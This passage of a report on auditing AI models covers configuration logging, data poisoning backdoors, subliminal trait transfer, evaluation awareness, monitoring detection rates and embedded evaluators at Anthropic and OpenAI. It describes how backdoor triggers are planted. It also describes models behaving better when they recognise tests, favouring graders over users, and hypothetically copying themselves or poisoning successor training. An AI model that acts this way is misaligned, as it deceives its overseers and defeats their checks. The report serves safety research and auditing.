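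| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, dated 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o, dated 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o, dated 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o, no date | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1, no date | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable of the dated model names returned 37 different codes in two months, though researchers widely treat these names as fixed versions. Two of its 11,600 answers picked at random have at most about a 19% chance of carrying the same code, because that chance can't exceed the share of the most common code. For gpt-4.1, the chance is at most about 7%.

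OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what changes the code, and a different chip or a new version of the serving software might be enough to change it. The weights behind the May 2024 version may never have changed. The codes do carry some information, since gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that version. But an auditor who treated every new code as a new system would have to start again almost every time. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

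#### What to record

An auditor therefore has to fix or log the other parts of the configuration directly. Ristea and Mavroudis list the parts that can affect behaviour, and the right-hand column suggests what to record for each:

| Part | What to fix or log |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of every system prompt, and anything else the provider adds to a user's message |
| Retrieval | The version of the document collection the model searches, and the passages it received |
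| Tools | Each tool's version and permissions, and every call with its result |
| Filters | The filters' versions and thresholds, and every request or answer they blocked or changed |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, seed, length limits and reasoning mode |
| Routing | The rule that chooses between models, and which commitment answered each request |
| Serving software and hardware | Software version, type of chip and number format |

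Hardware attestation can cover the prompts and code as well as the weights, as in Bicakci's system for scoring grant proposals. It is less useful for a model that searches the live web. The same attested software may find different pages tomorrow, so the auditor has to save the pages the model found.

Providers also run different configurations for different people at the same time. They try new versions on some customers, adapt to local laws and apply special rules to certain accounts. An auditor should therefore test from several countries and types of account. The fingerprint study used only one account, so it couldn't have detected such differences.

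If the provider won't cooperate, the auditor has to rely on the system's behaviour. To catch a provider that tunes its system to known test questions, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping two sets of questions. Anyone can use the public set to repeat the check, while the auditor keeps the other set secret and changes it regularly. If the answers to the public questions stay the same while the answers to the secret ones shift, the provider has probably adapted to the public set.

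In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) proposes a similar way to make the tests in a developer's own safety documents checkable. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, wants each deployed version's model ID to include a hash and developers to record complete test runs inside a trusted execution environment. The developer would also place a copy of the model in escrow and agree in advance when to reveal it, for instance once public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders could then check the old test results against the model itself. These checks would come too late to stop a bad release, but a developer that expects others to repeat its tests later has a reason to report the results accurately.

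### What known data leave open

An auditor can't determine how a model will behave from a complete list of its training data, even if they can read every document on the list. Two lines of research from 2025 show why.

#### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that whether an attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage, and for a large model even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text.

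They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. Each of these eight set-ups received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models in all. A poisoned document looked like this:

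1. up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary public document;
2. a trigger phrase;
3. between 400 and 900 tokens of random gibberish.

The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise measured at the end of training was over 200.

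The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. The share was 0.0035% for the smallest model, over 20 times as much, but the attack worked about equally well on both models.

An undeclared addition this small would escape the retraining checks of Choi and colleagues, and reading the declared data is also unlikely to help. If documents in the largest dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, it would contain 260 million of them, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. Guessing a well-chosen trigger is impractical, since there are about 209 billion possible eight-letter strings.

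A proof of training would be valid for all 72 models. The commitment is still useful once somebody discovers a trigger, because investigators can search the committed data for documents that contain the trigger and trace where they came from.

Writing gibberish is a fairly harmless fault, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during training. They also fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless the user added trigger words. Here, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. This backdoor slowly weakened as training continued on clean data, so later training may remove some of what an attacker planted. None of the models trained from scratch had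 more than 13 billion weights, and the pattern may change for models many times larger.

#### Subliminal learning

Even poisoned documents contain something that an auditor could recognise as odd. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which the data look harmless even to somebody who reads all of them:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance with the instruction that it is obsessed with cats.
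2. The teacher generates unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences like 845, 778, 982.
3. Researchers fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers, which never mention cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Sometimes the student model picks up the trait so strongly that it answers in cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model.

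A teacher model might pass on a harmful trait in the same way as a harmless obsession with cats. An audit function that searched the committed data for cats would correctly find none, even though the data passed on the obsession. A developer should therefore declare which model generated each part of its synthetic data and how it prompted that model, so that testers know which of the teacher's faults to look for in the student.

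How common the effect is in practice is still disputed. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small add-on to the model. If that is right, an auditor also needs to know how the developer trained on the data, which a training transcript would record. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

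### Hidden abilities and recognised tests

A test score measures what a model did for a particular tester. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a tester can show that it can't only by trying everything a determined user might try. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, includes better prompts, better tools, more attempts and sometimes fine-tuning.

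The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model breaks into a test server in 5% of attempts, then 20 attempts give:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%
```

A certificate based on one attempt per task would correctly show a 5% success rate. That figure is about right for a customer who will try once, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know what an attacker could do with repeated attempts.

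Safety arguments often depend on such estimates. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That argument is weaker if testers have underestimated the models' capabilities. The reviewers, who work for METR, weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

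#### Models that notice they are being tested

Testers also have to consider that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose that a model does something forbidden in 2% of ordinary tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Then:

```
measured rate = 10% × 2% = 0.2%
```

The test underestimates the problem tenfold. In 1,000 test tasks, the tester would expect to see the behaviour twice, with about a 14% chance of not seeing it at all. Proofs of every answer would be valid, since the model did behave well during the test.

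METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed, which suggested that they might have missed more. It recommended studying evaluation awareness more closely, along with whether the model could disguise bad intentions in its written reasoning.

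Experiments support the concern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The same collaboration found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked. Such a model would be especially likely to look good in a graded test.

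More realistic tasks should help, as they did in the CertClaim experiments, although a language model may notice clues that the simple text classifier used there missed. Testers can also read the model's raw reasoning for remarks about being tested, or compare its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, but they usually need the developer's help to do either.

### Evidence from use

Even a realistic test covers only the uses that the tester thought of. After release, people write to the model in dialect, paste in damaged files or ask for something illegal. Developers also connect the same weights to email accounts, databases and payment systems. When the model acts as an agent, a misunderstood request can lead to deleted files, rather than just a bad answer that the user can ignore.

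Short tests can also mislead about performance on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the work, it completes 99% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so their actual completion rate may be much higher. Evaluators can't calculate that rate from a score on short questions, so they have to run long tasks from beginning to end.

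#### Field trials

A field trial measures how well people and a model do a particular job together. The hospital could start by letting the model sort referral letters while staff sort the same letters as usual and ignore its answers, so that no patient is harmed if it marks a cancer referral as routine. The hospital could then randomly assign each new letter to staff who see the model's suggestion or to staff who don't, and compare how many urgent patients in each group get an appointment in time.

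Suppose that 80% of urgent patients do so now and the hospital hopes for 85%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, gives:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05²  ≈  900
```

The trial would need about 1,800 urgent patients in total. It would cover things a benchmark leaves out, such as whether tired staff start accepting every suggestion. But the result would apply only to this hospital and this configuration. If the provider changes the system prompt halfway through, the result will combine two different systems, so the hospital should record the configuration with each letter.

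#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can uncover failures that are too rare to show up in any trial. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a serious failure, its serious failure rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/*n*. A perfect record on 10,000 test tasks is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million such tasks a day would have about 300 serious failures daily. A month of use at that volume without a serious failure would lower the limit to about 1 in 10 million.

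That calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the monitors detect only a share *s* of them, the limit becomes:

```
highest plausible failure rate  ≈  3 / (s × n)
```

With monitors that detect 1% of failures, a month without alarms only shows that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000, or 10 failures a day. The developer should therefore measure the detection rate, *s*, for example by having trusted staff carry out forbidden actions and counting how many the monitors detect. Monitors can be worse than their owners believe. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

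In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is good evidence about failures that users can see, but weaker evidence about sabotage. A model that successfully concealed its actions wouldn't have caused a visible incident, and neither would a backdoor whose owner hasn't used it yet.

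#### Incident reports

Users, security researchers and employees sometimes notice problems that monitors were not designed to detect. An incident report lets investigators work out what happened. It should include the commitment to the weights, the rest of the configuration, the complete record of prompts and tool calls, and the permissions the agent had. With this information about Grok, regulators could have established which version produced the images and whether its replacement had the same fault.

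The number of incident reports is of little use by itself. A model with 40 incidents in 10 million tasks has a better record than one with 20 incidents in a million, and a company that encourages its staff to report problems will seem worse than one that discourages reporting. Regulators also need to know how much people used each model and how the company looks for incidents.

Evidence from public use can also arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or poison the training of its successor. Apollo Research adds that these risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, including whether its monitors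 cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. An outsider who tests the finished model can't see these procedures or what the model did inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Somebody independent therefore has to inspect the company from the inside. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that developers let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions those agents have and whether the models are aligned. GovAI wants the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

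METR had already tried a more limited version in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic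 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

This exception proved important three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

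Readers would have had reason to want that evidence because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No proof about the models could have settled this question, because the answer depended on how people interpreted the evidence.

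A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White confirmed METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that keeping information from the public is no reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

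Byrne has a point. Confidential disclosure to a second reader would protect most of Anthropic's secrets, though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. METR could also publish a salted hash of the full report. The hash would reveal nothing, but a committee that later received the report could use it to confirm that nobody had changed the report since.

The terms of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues seem worse because Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely, but Anthropic removed nothing. That review was based only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, while the November assessment drew on extensive internal data. When an evaluator sees more internal data, more of its report may depend on evidence that readers can't check.

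#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo Research accepted. Two of the agreements compare as follows:

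| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts |
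| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits | Nothing learned from employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

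Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the participating staff. The restriction on internal models seems the most serious, because the public won't learn what Transluce finds in models that customers haven't used yet. Only the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

METR's planned work at OpenAI would fill an important gap in the proofs, because no good protocol exists for proving reinforcement learning runs. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest such run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It will be able to sample the run's checkpoints and records and choose its own priorities within the agreed access.

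*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. Both judgements seem fair. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and its terms will show whether the restrictions were temporary.

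Besides access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, whom EconoTimes cites. If the company gave a second team access, a commitment to the weights and a log of the configuration would let that team repeat an embedded evaluator's tests on the same system.

### A checklist

| Open question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
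|---|---|
| Is today's service the one that the auditor tested? | A signed record of the whole configuration, proofs or attestation for sampled answers, and repeated tests from several countries and accounts |
| Did somebody plant a backdoor? | Records of where the documents came from, searches of the committed data, and tests with any triggers that investigators find |
| Did another model pass on a trait? | A list of the models that generated training data, the prompts they received, and tests for their known faults |
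| Can the model do more than its score suggests? | Results from testers who had many attempts, good tools and permission to fine-tune |
| Did the model recognise the test? | Its raw reasoning during the test, and a comparison with its behaviour in real tasks |
| Will it help in this workplace? | A randomised trial with the workplace's own staff and cases |
| How often does it fail in rare but serious ways? | Monitoring records, with the number of tasks and a measured detection rate |
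| What caused a particular failure? | An incident report with the commitment, configuration, prompts, tool calls and permissions |
| Does the developer use its unreleased models safely? | Reports from independent evaluators who can see those models, the logs and the staff's response to alarms |
| Should readers believe the evaluators? | Published terms of access, a list of refusals and redactions, and a second independent reader of the full report |
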